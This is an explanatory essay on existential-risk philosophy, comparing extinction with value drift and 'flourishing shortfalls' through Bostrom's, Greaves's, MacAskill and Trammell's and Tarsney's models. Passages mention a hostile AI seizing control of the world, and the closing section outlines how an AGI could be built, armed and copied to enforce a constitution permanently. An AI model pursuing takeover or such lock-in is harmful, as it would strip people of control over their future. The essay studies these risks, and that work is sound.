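# Objections to ranking flourishing shortfalls alongside extinction in risk tallies

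## What are extinction, value drift and a flourishing shortfall, and which count as existential catastrophes?

The study of existential risk concerns threats that could end humanity's future or ruin it for good, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. Human extinction is the central case, but since the early 2000s philosophers in the field have also included some futures in which people or their successors survive, such as a world under permanent tyranny.

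Value-eroding drift is gradual change, often through competition and selection, that leaves future agents with less of what makes a future worth having. It can produce a flourishing shortfall, the gap between the value a surviving civilisation achieves and the value of the best feasible future. A civilisation might also fall short without any drift, by settling early on mediocre institutions, while one that drifts for a few centuries might notice, change course and lose very little in the end.

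### Extinction and the wider notion of catastrophe

Extinction needs a careful definition. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe must lie in dying out early. The species as such also doesn't matter much. If *Homo sapiens* evolved into something else, or gave way to enhanced descendants or machines, an impartial observer would have no cause for regret provided that the successors were also intelligent and sentient (able to feel). Greaves therefore thinks the best definition of this kind is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

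The wider notion comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2002 he defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. His 2013 version speaks of premature extinction or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In the 2013 paper he also sorted the outcomes into four classes, using the idea of technological maturity, a state in which a civilisation has nearly all the productive power and control over nature that it could feasibly have:

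- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never gets there, for instance because civilisation collapses and does not recover.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity, but in a form that permits only a small part of the value it could have had, and nobody can put this right.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

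In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord shortened the definition to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This covers extinction, since an extinct humanity has no potential left. Greaves notes that Ord uses "humanity" as shorthand for something like Bostrom's longer phrase.

On these definitions, an existential catastrophe can happen even if humanity survives and no one dies. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of a hostile AI that takes control of the world and keeps some humans alive, much as people conserve giant pandas. It also lists evolutionary processes that irrevocably wear away everything of value.

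### How selection could remove what people value

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) explains how that could happen without a sudden disaster such as a war or plague. It argues against the comfortable belief that evolution will continue in the direction that produced consciousness, language and culture.

Bostrom's main scenario starts with mind uploading, the scanning of a brain in enough detail to run it as software. Some people upload themselves and make many copies. Researchers then learn to isolate particular abilities as modules and to connect modules taken from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily and so earn more, which pushes minds towards standard parts. An upload might first rent a module for arithmetic, then one for language, then one to manage its own affairs. Uploads that prefer to think for themselves may enjoy doing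 so, but they are less efficient and lose ground over time. Eventually there may be only single modules and vast colonies of modules, with no place for human-like minds. If none of these entities is conscious, the result is a rich and technically advanced society with nobody in it to benefit. Bostrom thinks conscious machines would matter morally, so his objection is to the absence of consciousness rather than to silicon as such.

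The step about niches is the most open to doubt. Bundles of abilities about the size of a human mind might be the most efficient arrangement, because a mathematics module may have to fit one particular language module, and both may have to fit whatever directs them. Bostrom accepts this possibility but replies that human minds may be the best design only under the limits of biological neurons, and that copying and fast links between minds would remove those limits.

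In a second scenario, a population stays fully conscious but loses most of what makes life good. People enjoy humour, love, games, art and friendship because those tastes helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. In a different economy, the fittest workers might be those who want only repetitive labour, and such workers could come to make up the population.

Bostrom argues that selection has not done this already because humanity is out of evolutionary equilibrium. Most people do not try to maximise their number of descendants, and human children take years to grow up, so for two centuries economies have grown faster than populations and incomes have risen. Uploads would need no childhood, so they could double in number within days, far faster than any economy, until average income fell to subsistence. They would then have little left to spend on anything that did not pay for itself.

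Extravagant display offers some hope, because future agents might keep art or play to advertise qualities that others cannot easily check. This is partly why peacocks grow large tails and humans write poetry. But much display in nature serves sexual selection, whereas uploads would reproduce by copying themselves. Display would also be unnecessary if an auditor could inspect agents directly, and some surviving displays might have no value in themselves, such as destroying property to show rank.

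Agents can lose such a contest without dying out. Those who keep consciousness and leisure, whom Bostrom calls eudaemonic, might survive without falling in number while their share of the world's wealth shrinks. Suppose that they and their single-minded rivals start with equal wealth, and that eudaemonic wealth grows by 2 per cent a year and rival wealth by 3 per cent. After 500 years the eudaemonic agents are almost 20,000 times richer than at the start but hold less than 1 per cent of all wealth. Bostrom counts this type of outcome as a disaster despite their gains, because the rivals have used up resources that could have gone to something worthwhile.

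He does not claim that any of this will happen. He argues that the evidence gives no strong reason to expect either good or bad results from unguided evolution, and that if evolution would go badly by default, only a world order able to coordinate at the highest level could change its course.

### Three ways for drift to end

Bostrom's mechanism is compatible with quite different endings, and the dispute over ranking drift beside extinction turns on keeping them apart.

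Near-total erosion is value drift that irreversibly leaves almost nothing of value. The society of unconscious modules is the clearest case. It would even count as extinction under the definition that requires sentient life for survival. Bostrom's wording mentions only intelligent life, so under it the same society would count as a destruction of potential.

Partial erosion is value drift that leaves the future decent but far below its potential. For example, firm property rights might stop the decline, so that eudaemonic agents permanently keep a quarter of all resources and live well on them. Or everyone might be conscious and reasonably content, but work much more and love, play and explore much less than they could have.

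Corrected drift is drift that a civilisation notices and reverses before much of the future's value has gone. A late reversal may restore people's values without restoring the resources that their rivals consumed in the meantime. A civilisation that recovers its values after losing three quarters of its resources ends up with partial erosion.

Bostrom's definition covers near-total erosion, since the loss is permanent and drastic, but not corrected drift, since that loss is not permanent. Ord's short wording does not mention permanence, but Greaves reports that Ord intends that condition too. Partial erosion is permanent, so whether it counts depends, for Bostrom, on whether the loss is "drastic" and, for Ord, on how much potential must be lost before it counts as destroyed. Bostrom's class of flawed realisation, in which only a "small part" of possible value is achieved, suggests a demanding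 standard, but a quarter is not obviously a small part or a large one.

### Expected value and views about future people

Some philosophers have tried to replace "potential" with something measurable, and their proposals rely on a few ideas from decision theory and ethics.

Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A future with an equal chance of being worth either 100 or 0 has an expected value of 50.

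Numbers like these depend on a view about what makes one future better than another. On the total view, an outcome is better the greater the sum of wellbeing in it, whoever has it. Since the future could contain vastly more people than are alive now, premature extinction is an immense loss on this view, and so is a permanent fall in the number or welfare of future people. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. It is not obvious that extinction is worse for the people it prevents from ever existing, so it is much less clear how bad extinction is on this view, beyond the harm to those alive at the time. Greaves observes that people who doubt that extinction is bad will probably still want a word for the other catastrophes, such as a permanent tyranny.

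For simplicity, she assumes that premature extinction would be enormously bad, and she defines an existential catastrophe as any event about as bad as that or worse. Anyone who adopts this definition has to show that a given value drift would be at least about as bad as extinction before calling it an existential catastrophe, so they can't use the label as evidence that it would be.

### Drawing the line by expected value

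Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and allows no escape. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano kills everyone. Most of the damage came with the takeover, but a definition based on extinction would place the catastrophe at the eruption. Bostrom's definition avoids this problem because it also counts the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Cotton-Barratt and Ord then change the story so that there is a slight chance of escape. If the takeover is not an existential catastrophe, the term leaves out the sort of event people should strive to avoid. If it is one and humanity later escapes, the loss was not permanent, although the definition requires it to be. They argue that potential comes in degrees, and define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of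 expected value. An escape against the odds then counts as the opposite, an "existential eucatastrophe".

Greaves reaches a similar conclusion. She argues that "potential" amounts to expected value, after rejecting two other readings. The first is the best future that remains possible. On this reading, a dictatorship that humanity has a 1 per cent chance of overthrowing would leave potential intact, and so would near-total erosion with some faint chance of recovery. Even extinction would, because there is a fantastically small probability that a random physical fluctuation restores everybody. The second reading is how well things would go if humanity acted as well as possible from now on. This fails because the scenarios that worry people are mostly ones in which humanity does not act well. Drift through competition is plainly one of these, since everyone could stop but nobody does.

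Her preferred definition requires the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. Leaving permanence aside, an event C qualifies if

E[V] − E[V given C] > α × (E[V] − E[V given X]),

where V is value, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is the fraction that counts as large. The bracket on the right is what extinction now would cost. Greaves suggests 90 per cent for α and says that 50 per cent would also be reasonable, since the concept is vague and the number should be too.

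The choice matters a lot. Suppose, for example, that extinction has a value of 0, the best feasible future has a value of 100, and the future's current expected value is 60.

| Outcome of drift | Value of the future | Share of expected value lost | Catastrophe at 50%? | Catastrophe at 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-total erosion | 2 | 97% | Yes | Yes |
| Partial erosion, severe | 25 | 58% | Yes | No |
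| Partial erosion, milder | 40 | 33% | No | No |
| Corrected drift | 59 | 2% | No | No |

Defining "drastic" numerically does not settle the middle rows. It also affects any comparison with a flourishing shortfall, because the table measures losses against what people can expect now, while a shortfall measures them against the best feasible future. If everybody already foresees that competition will wear values down, the present expectation might be 30 instead of 60. The severe case would then lose 5 points out of 30, about 17 per cent, which is no catastrophe on either threshold, but its shortfall would still be 75 points out of 100. Greaves makes the general point, without reference to drift, that when a bad outcome is already close to certain, its arrival barely changes expected value, whereas the unlikely good outcome would be momentous.

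An expected-value definition leaves out drift that is likely to be corrected, but may include drift that is corrected only by luck. Suppose near-total erosion sets in with a 1 per cent chance of full correction, so that the expected value of the future falls from 60 to about 2.6. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call that a catastrophe when it happens, even if the correction then comes, and would call the recovery a eucatastrophe.

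Two refinements by Greaves are especially relevant to value drift. She imagines a dictatorship that is secretly permanent while its subjects go on hoping. Their expectations collapse when they learn the truth, but she thinks it more natural to say that the catastrophe happened at the takeover. Her definition therefore counts only the losses an event would cause, not those it would merely reveal. If historians in 2500 prove that values became unrecoverable in 2300, the catastrophe happened in 2300. Her requirement that the loss be permanent rules out another case, in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of tortured people whose suffering ends within the century. The loss could be as large as that from extinction, but the future afterward is normal, and she thinks it reasonable to reserve "existential catastrophe" for losses that persist.

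Value drift fits all these definitions awkwardly because they define events. Greaves remarks that founding a first self-sufficient settlement in space is naturally an event, while never founding one is not. Slow drift can also occur without any identifiable event. She also discusses a version, which she likes less, that uses the objective chances at two dates to measure how far expected value has fallen between them. Suppose that the chance of correcting the drift dwindles, and that each decade in which nobody acts removes 2 per cent of the remaining expected value. The loss in any single decade is far below either threshold, but the total loss over 350 years is more than half.

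Losses too small to count as "drastic" on any plausible reading can still matter if they last. In an example from *Beyond Existential Risk*, governments can form a strong world government that cuts the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 per cent to zero but makes civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all future times. If the future without that government is worth 100 provided humanity survives, refusing has an expected value of 99 and accepting 95. Someone who considered only existential catastrophe would accept. Bostrom himself has written that the concept is most useful when likely futures are either very good or very bad, and less useful when they vary continuously between those extremes, which is where partial erosion lies.

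## What is the case for ranking a shortfall beside extinction?

People usually state extinction risk as a probability, whereas a flourishing shortfall is a matter of degree, so comparing them requires a common unit. In Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), William MacAskill and Philip Trammell measure both as fractions of the value of the best feasible future. They conclude that the shortfall is the larger problem, perhaps by a factor of about a hundred.

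### The two-factor model

MacAskill and Trammell use "value" for the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. The best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of the outcomes that a person thinks possible, so that person sees only a 1 in 10,000 chance of anything better. The derivation then takes four steps:

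1. Split the future into the years before 2100 and the years after, assuming that the value of the two periods simply adds up. Drop the years before 2100, on the longtermist view that almost all expected value lies in the distant future.
2. Separate the cases in which civilisation survives this century from those in which it does not. Not surviving means that by 2100 something has essentially guaranteed a future of near-zero value, so these cases add almost nothing to the total.
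3. Among the cases in which civilisation survives this century, separate those in which it also survives for a vastly longer period, such as the next billion years. If it fails at some point in between, most of the possible value never arrives, so these cases add almost nothing either.
4. Assume that nobody can change the probability of surviving the later centuries and that it is the same whatever people do now. A constant multiplier cannot alter the ranking of two actions, so drop it.

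After step 3 the expected value of the future is roughly

E[V] ≈ S × L × F,

where S is the probability of surviving this century, L is the probability of surviving the later centuries given that, and F is the expected value of a future that survives throughout. Step 4 removes L and leaves S × F. MacAskill and Trammell call this the SF model, with S for Surviving and F for Flourishing. They also assume that F is positive, since otherwise it would be harmful to raise the odds of survival.

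A future counts as "near-zero" if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, on a scale where the best feasible future is 100. MacAskill and Trammell reject a cut-off of exactly zero because even a future under a hostile AI is unlikely to be worth exactly nothing. With the looser cut-off, S comes close to what people mean by avoiding existential catastrophe. Bostrom's rule of thumb for altruists, Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, so someone who followed it in this model might try only to raise S.

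### How large is each loss?

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, the series of essays to which the paper is a supplement, illustrates the model with S at 80 per cent and F at 10 per cent, figures close to his own views. The future's expected value is then 8 per cent of the best feasible future. Removing all risk of not surviving would raise it to 10, a gain of 2 points. Removing the whole shortfall would raise it to 80, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. (Doing both would bring it to 100, so another 18 points are available only to a civilisation that solves both problems.)

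On the same numbers, raising F from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing all the risk to survival. This comparison is the more useful one for value drift, because drift is only one possible cause of a shortfall. If preventing drift added 2.5 points to F, about a thirty-sixth of the whole gap, drift would rank level with all threats to survival this century combined.

The general formula is easy to derive. Raising S to 1 changes the value of the future from S × F to F, a gain of (1 − S)F. Raising F to 1 changes it from S × F to S, a gain of S(1 − F). The ratio of the two gains is

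R = S(1 − F) / ((1 − S)F).

Eliminating the shortfall would gain S − SF, and guaranteeing survival would gain F − SF. The first gain exceeds the second by S − F, which is 70 points in the standard example. The shortfall is therefore the larger problem when F is lower than S, non-survival is larger when F is higher, and the two are equal when F = S.

R compares solving all of one problem with solving all of the other, or equally 1 per cent of one with 1 per cent of the other. MacAskill and Trammell prefer this measure, but they also compare adding one percentage point to S with adding one to F. A point added to F is worth S/F times as much as a point added to S, so this ratio, like R, equals 1 when F = S.

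| S | F | One point of F against one point of S | Whole shortfall against whole risk (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,801 |

MacAskill and Trammell regard 1.9 to 9,801 as a reasonable range for R. They lean towards the higher end and settle on roughly 100 after allowing for uncertainty. MacAskill adds that a person who gives some weight to the extreme cases may have an expected ratio above their median estimate.

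However, averaging ratios is a poor way to handle the uncertainty, because a decision should depend on the expected gain from each kind of work. If someone thinks the top and bottom rows of the table equally likely, the average of their ratios is about 4,900. Removing the risk to survival would gain 17.5 points in the top row and 0.01 in the bottom row, for an average of about 8.8. Removing the shortfall would gain 32.5 and 98, for an average of about 65, which is only about 7.5 times as large. With just these two cases, reaching a ratio of 100 would require giving the top row a probability of about 5 per cent. The shortfall is still larger than the risk to survival, but a modest chance that F is as high as 50 per cent removes most of the difference.

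MacAskill and Trammell also consider that something else might use the resources if humans did not. They think it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation if only *Homo sapiens* died out. This makes S higher than it looks, since some human extinctions would not end Earth-originating intelligent life. They also think there is about an even chance that aliens would settle this part of the cosmos if nobody from Earth did. This possibility lowers F, because some of what Earth's descendants achieve would replace what the aliens would have achieved. Suppose that aliens would otherwise have used half of the resources, that each side would use resources equally well, and that they would split the contested ones evenly. If F was 10 per cent before, it falls to 7.5/97.5, or about 7.7 per cent. The adjustment is small here, but both effects increase R.

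None of these figures shows where an extra hour or pound would do the most good, because that also depends on how neglected and how tractable each problem is. A problem's tractability is how much of it a given increase in effort would solve. MacAskill and Trammell regard tractability as the weakest point in their case and claim only that the two kinds of work are of comparable priority.

### Do poor odds of survival defeat the argument?

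In his forum post *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), MacAskill concedes that the argument "doesn't go through" for people who think doom very likely. He cites lower estimates, including about 4 per cent for extinction from the forecasting site Metaculus, 1 per cent from a survey of experienced forecasters, and 16 per cent from Ord for any kind of existential catastrophe this century. One reader objected that people become more pessimistic the longer they work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), so a risk below 10 per cent is not credible. Others answered that pessimists are more likely to enter the field, and that people who reject the arguments for pessimism have little reason to publish their views.

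The F = S rule shows how much this dispute matters. The table gives R, the size of the shortfall relative to the risk, for several combinations.

| Probability of surviving (S) | F = 5% | F = 10% | F = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 361 | 171 | 19 |
| 80% | 76 | 36 | 4 |
| 50% | 19 | 9 | 1 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 2.3 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

For someone who puts F at 10 per cent, non-survival is the larger problem only if the risk exceeds 90 per cent. At a risk of 50 per cent, far above any of the estimates MacAskill cites, the shortfall is still nine times as large a problem as non-survival. So if F is low, he concedes more than he needs to. The reader who objected thought the argument required survival to be nearly certain. Another reader explained that it requires only that civilisation is closer to the ceiling on S than to the ceiling on F.

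The pessimist's better reply is to argue that F is high. If F is 50 per cent, the two problems are equal when the chance of survival is also 50 per cent. Some pessimists may have reason to put F higher still. One reader suggested that a civilisation which came through the arrival of superintelligent AI with fair government intact could rely on its AI for lasting safety. Someone who also expected that AI to deliver most of the available value might put S at 30 per cent and F at 70 per cent. Non-survival would then be more than five times as large a problem as the shortfall. The ranking therefore depends on F as well as on the chance of doom. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse argue that F is low, because the best futures are a narrow target and later generations are unlikely to aim for it.

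### Which worlds get saved?

The calculations so far treat S and F as unrelated. MacAskill and Trammell argue that they are linked in a way that makes saving the world less valuable than it seems. If someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the world must have been dangerous, and a dangerous world is probably badly run in other ways too.

Their example uses two equally likely states of the world. In the well-run state, F is 19 per cent and the risk of existential catastrophe is 2 per cent. In the badly run state, F is 1 per cent and the risk is 38 per cent. On average, F is 10 per cent and the risk is 20 per cent, as before. But 95 out of every 100 catastrophes would occur in the badly run state, because the risk there is 19 times as high. Someone who learns that their efforts averted a catastrophe should therefore be 95 per cent confident that the world is badly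 run. The expected F in the rescued world is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 19, or 1.9 per cent, instead of 10 per cent.

In this example, ending all the risk to survival would gain 0.38 points rather than 2, and ending the shortfall in both states would gain about 70. The ratio of the second gain to the first therefore rises from 36 to about 185. MacAskill and Trammell see no strong argument for a matching discount on flourishing, since worlds in which people raise F do not seem especially likely to be dangerous. They add in a note that the rescued world could even have negative expected value, because dangerous worlds may also contain more threats and more large-scale suffering.

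How much this discount applies depends on the danger. An asteroid is as likely to hit a well-run world as a badly run one, so deflecting it provides no evidence about how well the world is run, and the estimate of F stays at 10 per cent. Some ways of raising S might even save better worlds than average. Trammell, who first set out the basic argument in 2018, gives the example of moral circle expansion, which means persuading people to care about a wider range of beings. He thinks it might reduce existential risk in the long run by reducing wars, but only if it succeeded in its main aim, so the worlds it saved would disproportionately be good ones.

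MacAskill and Trammell consider a link that runs the other way. If good algorithms can get enormous capability out of a given amount of computing, dangerous AI would arrive faster, which raises the risk of takeover, but a surviving civilisation could also produce more value with the same machines. Preventing a takeover would be evidence for this kind of world. They think this argument is weaker than their main one because it is unclear how strong either connection is, and they call the question debatable.

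A reader of MacAskill's post offered a more general reply. Rivalry between scientists, companies and countries has driven much of human progress, and it also drives the risk from AI. A world under a single all-powerful government might be safer but achieve less. If so, the worlds that need rescuing may be the more promising ones.

Reversing the example shows how much this would matter. Suppose the competitive world has an F of 19 per cent and a risk of 38 per cent, and the tightly controlled world has an F of 1 per cent and a risk of 2 per cent. The rescued world is then worth 18.1 per cent in expectation, nearly twice the average. Ending the risk would gain 3.6 points and ending the shortfall about 74, so the ratio falls from 36 to about 20. Ending the shortfall therefore still gains more, even with a correlation as strong as the one MacAskill and Trammell imagine but in the opposite direction.

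MacAskill accepted the historical claim about competition, with caveats, but doubted that it applies to a world with very advanced AI. Liberal societies have done well partly because they were good at science and growth, which he expects every later society to achieve. Sharing resources widely has also worked well because extra wealth benefits any one person less and less. If the value of the future instead grows in proportion to resources, a real chance of a near-best outcome under one ruler could be worth more than a guaranteed acceptable outcome. He said he felt torn and shared the reader's general preference for decentralised power.

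Another reader said that their estimate of doom depended mostly on technical facts, such as how hard alignment is, which have little to do with how good the future would be. MacAskill answered that the argument concerns only catastrophes that someone's effort averted. In those cases the problem was solvable but nobody else had solved it, which suggests a world in some disorder. That inference is fair when people ignored warnings, but weaker when only a handful of people could see the technical problem. MacAskill himself called the whole argument a throwaway that would matter a great deal if true.

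### Where value drift falls in the model

In the SF model, value drift can lower either S or F. If competition leads to a society of unconscious modules and the process becomes unstoppable before 2100, the drift lowers S, just as extinction would. As on Greaves's definition, the date that matters is when the loss becomes unavoidable, even if the last conscious beings do not disappear until 2400. Drift that destroys only part of the future's value lowers F instead.

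The 0.1-point cut-off puts much severe erosion under F. If people currently expect a future worth 8 per cent of the best feasible one, a fall to 2 per cent would destroy three quarters of the expected value. That is an existential catastrophe on Greaves's 50 per cent threshold, but it counts as survival in the SF model.

The ranking also depends on where the cut-off for survival lies. Suppose S is 80 per cent and F is 10 per cent, where F is the average of two equally likely outcomes: severe drift to a value of 2 per cent, and a better future worth 18 per cent. If the cut-off rises to 5 per cent, severe drift counts as not surviving, so S falls to 40 per cent, F rises to 18 per cent, and the ratio between the two problems drops from 36 to about 3. The world is the same in both cases, but much of what counted as a shortfall now counts as a failure to survive.

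MacAskill and Trammell concede that some AI takeovers and human coups would count as failures to survive while others would merely lower F, which they find unintuitive. They considered dividing futures by whether humans stay in control, but thought the line too blurry, and futures without human control need not be worthless. They also don't want to win the argument by reclassifying efforts to prevent AI takeover as work on flourishing. The same caution should apply to drift, so anyone who uses a figure like 36 to rank drift beside extinction should say how much of the shortfall consists of futures that most people would call ruined.

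Drift also bears on the assumption that F is positive. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026), a reader argued that self-modification and evolutionary selection of beliefs will make future people very different from present ones, so the future should be neutral in expectation. As F approaches zero, R grows without limit, because ensuring survival gains almost nothing. If F is negative, R cannot be used for ranking. With S at 80 per cent and F at minus 5 per cent, guaranteeing survival would lose 1 point, while reaching the best feasible future would still gain 84 points. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reader's critique, raises a similar objection to a related model in the series, in which value is a product of factors between zero and one. It describes possible futures worse than nothing, including one that spreads suffering wildlife through the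 universe and one that ignores the interests of digital beings. Moorhouse said in the thread that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, and that they did not think such futures very unlikely.

Slow drift creates the biggest gap in the model. Suppose that values are healthy in 2100, with nothing yet settled, and that competition then erodes them almost completely over the next thousand years. S is unaffected because civilisation has survived this century, and F is unaffected because it describes only futures that survive throughout. The loss belongs to L, the probability of surviving the later centuries, which MacAskill and Trammell hold fixed.

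They defend this as a simplification. As MacAskill told a reader who raised the issue, a low L reduces the value of work on S and of work on F in the same proportion, so it cancels out of the comparison. If L is 50 per cent in the standard example, ending this century's risk gains 1 point instead of 2 and ending the shortfall gains 36 instead of 72, so the ratio is still 36. But the comparison leaves out the value of raising L itself. Going from 50 to 100 per cent would gain 4 points, four times as much as ending all the risk this century. MacAskill expects that ways of raising L, such as making human decisions wiser and more reflective, would look more like work on flourishing than work on survival. That seems right for slow drift, which a civilisation would have to notice and agree to stop, but less right for later wars or engineered plagues, which would also lower L but need much the same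 precautions as they do today.

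## Is extinction final in a way that drift is not?

Extinction leaves nobody who could reverse it. A civilisation whose values have drifted still has people or their successors, along with records and tools, and its members may notice what they have lost and recover it. Survival therefore has what economists call option value, the worth of keeping a choice open. On this objection, a risk tally that ranks drift alongside extinction treats a possibly reversible loss as if it were permanent.

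### How likely would correction have to be?

Suppose that the risk of extinction is 2 per cent, and that drift affects half of the worlds that survive and reduces their value to a tenth of what it would have been. Suppose also that an undamaged future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. If nobody ever corrects the drift, the average surviving world is worth 55, and the future as a whole is worth 0.98 × 55, or 53.9. Ending drift would then gain 44.1 points, about 40 times the 1.1 points gained by ending the extinction risk.

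Let c be the chance that a drifted civilisation corrects itself completely, and soon enough to lose nothing. The average surviving world is then worth 100 − 45(1 − c).

| Chance of correction (c) | Value of the average surviving world | Gain from ending extinction risk | Gain from ending drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55 | 1.1 | 44.1 |
| 50% | 77.5 | 1.6 | 22.1 |
| 90% | 95.5 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| 95.6% | 98 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
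| 99% | 99.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

If the risk of extinction is 2 per cent, ending drift is worth more than ending that risk unless the chance of correction exceeds about 96 per cent. If the risk is 16 per cent, the threshold falls to about 64 per cent. But correction usually involves some loss. If every drifted civilisation recovered its values but only after losing 4 per cent of the future's value, drift would still do as much expected damage as the 2 per cent risk of extinction.

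The two-factor model that MacAskill uses already allows for correction, because F averages over every surviving future, including those in which people discover and correct the error. In the example, c enters through F. Anyone who estimates F properly and then adds extra value to survival because drift might be reversed counts the correction twice. The disagreement is therefore about how large F is, and someone who puts it at 10 per cent must think that corrections are rare, late or incomplete.

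The objection still works as a warning about how people estimate F. They can easily picture a dismal end state and give it a low value without asking how many civilisations would recover from it. Unlike extinction, drift leaves people who could change course, but that is worth little if they don't want to. They may not, since agents who have come to prefer endless repetitive work would see nothing to correct. Reflection might bring some civilisations back, though how reliably it leads to good values is a separate dispute.

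Option value is also a reason to do more than survive. MacAskill's near-term goal is "viatopia", a state in which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes even though it doesn't yet know what they are. He expects such a society would have very low existential risk, many competing moral views and many futures still open. If survival is valuable because it keeps options open, a change that closes most of them without killing anyone destroys much of that value.

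### Does everything except extinction wash out?

A more radical version of the objection, which *Beyond Existential Risk* calls persistence scepticism, holds that the effects of all events other than the extinction of human-originating civilisation eventually fade, whether good or bad. This includes the effects of dictatorships, world wars and revolutions in values. If this is true, drift doesn't belong in a long-term tally.

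However, the view supports a narrower rule than Maxipok, because it implies that a sceptic should maximise the chance that human-originating civilisation survives, not that we avoid every existential catastrophe. If an AI killed everyone and went on to build its own civilisation, that would count as survival. To call this outcome a lasting disaster, the sceptic has to judge that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one for a very long time. Yet the sceptic said nobody could make that sort of judgement about, for example, American or Chinese dominance. A sceptic might reply that human futures resemble one another far more than they resemble AI futures. MacAskill answers that human futures may also differ enormously in value.

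Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, offers a way to measure how much it matters whether an effect fades. He considers strategies that try to put the world into a better state in the hope that it will stay there. Such a strategy has long-run benefits only if the better state lasts once reached and the worse one would have lasted otherwise. Extinction and drift differ on the second condition, because a civilisation that has drifted might recover, whereas an extinct one tends to stay extinct.

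Tarsney's model represents fading through "exogenous nullifying events", which set the state of the world regardless of what it was before. Suppose that someone prevents extinction. A later catastrophe that destroys civilisation anyway is a negative nullifying event. The arrival of a new civilisation, which would have filled the gap if humanity had died out, is a positive one. After the first event of either kind, the original effort no longer makes any difference. If such events occur at an average rate of r per year, the chance that the effort still matters after t years is e^(−rt), and its expected value is

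EV = p × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt,

where p is the change in the probability of reaching the good state and v(t) is the value at stake per year at time t.

He then compares two ways of spending $1 million: on health programmes in poor countries, which he estimates would provide 10,000 years of healthy life, and on reducing existential risk. He sets p at 2 in 100 trillion by assuming that all of humanity's labour over the next thousand years could raise the chance of survival by only one percentage point. In one version of the model, civilisation stays on Earth and produces the same value every year. In the other, it spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, so its resources grow roughly with the cube of time. The table gives the risk grant's value as a multiple of the health grant's.

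| Average time between nullifying events | Civilisation stays on Earth | Civilisation spreads through space |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,200 |
| 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |

The break-even rate is about one event per 7,400 years if civilisation spreads through space, and about one per 83 million years if it does not. Tarsney chose most of his other figures to be unfavourable to work on the far future, so the multiples matter less than how they change with an effect's duration. With space settlement, an effect that lasts ten times longer can be up to 10,000 times more valuable, because civilisation is largest in the additional years.

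He concludes that the rate of nullifying events may be much higher for changes to institutions or social values than for survival, which favours the objection. Such changes seem easier to undo than extinction, and people who miss one chance to make them can often try again later. Suppose that a reform of values faces one nullifying event every 10,000 years and survival faces one every million, with everything else equal. The reform is then worth 100 times less than the same improvement in survival if civilisation stays on Earth, and about 14 million times less if it spreads into space.

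The gap is that large only if we are sure of the rates. Expected value averages over the possible rates, and the low ones dominate the average. If the reform has even a 1 in 1,000 chance of being as durable as survival, its expected value in the space version rises from 3.3 to more than 47,000, and the gap shrinks from 14 million to about 1,000. Tarsney uses the same kind of reasoning to defend work on extinction risk, though he is uneasy that the case may depend on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. If the chance that values could become permanent is tens of per cent, extinction loses most of the advantage it gets from being final, and that conclusion doesn't rely on tiny probabilities.

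Constant change does not by itself make the effects of an intervention fade. Tarsney gives the example of a society whose moral quality moves up or down at random, with equal chances each way. Pushing it up one step raises its expected quality by one step at every later time, although it never settles anywhere. An improvement fades only if something pulls society back to where it would have been. Selection could do this. If competition keeps rewarding single-minded agents, as in Bostrom's evolutionary scenario, a society that resists once will face the same pressure in the next century. Preventing that kind of drift requires lasting institutions, so efforts to prevent it are worth much less if institutions cannot last.

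### How could values become permanent?

MacAskill replies to the sceptics in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He accepts that civilisation has been in constant flux so far, but doubts that the future will be as changeable. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves wildly until it settles into one slot. People in the past could not control the distant future because they died, could not fix the values of the next generation, and could not build institutions that would faithfully pursue their goals after their deaths. He thinks advanced technology could remove all these limits.

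The most detailed proposal concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any intellectual work people can. MacAskill summarises an argument that Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make in *AGI and Lock-in*. Suppose that one country, alliance or company dominates the world and wants to preserve a constitution for ever. It could proceed as follows:

1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
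2. Give that AGI the power to enforce it, for instance by building every military and police robot to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from making disloyal ones.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy it.
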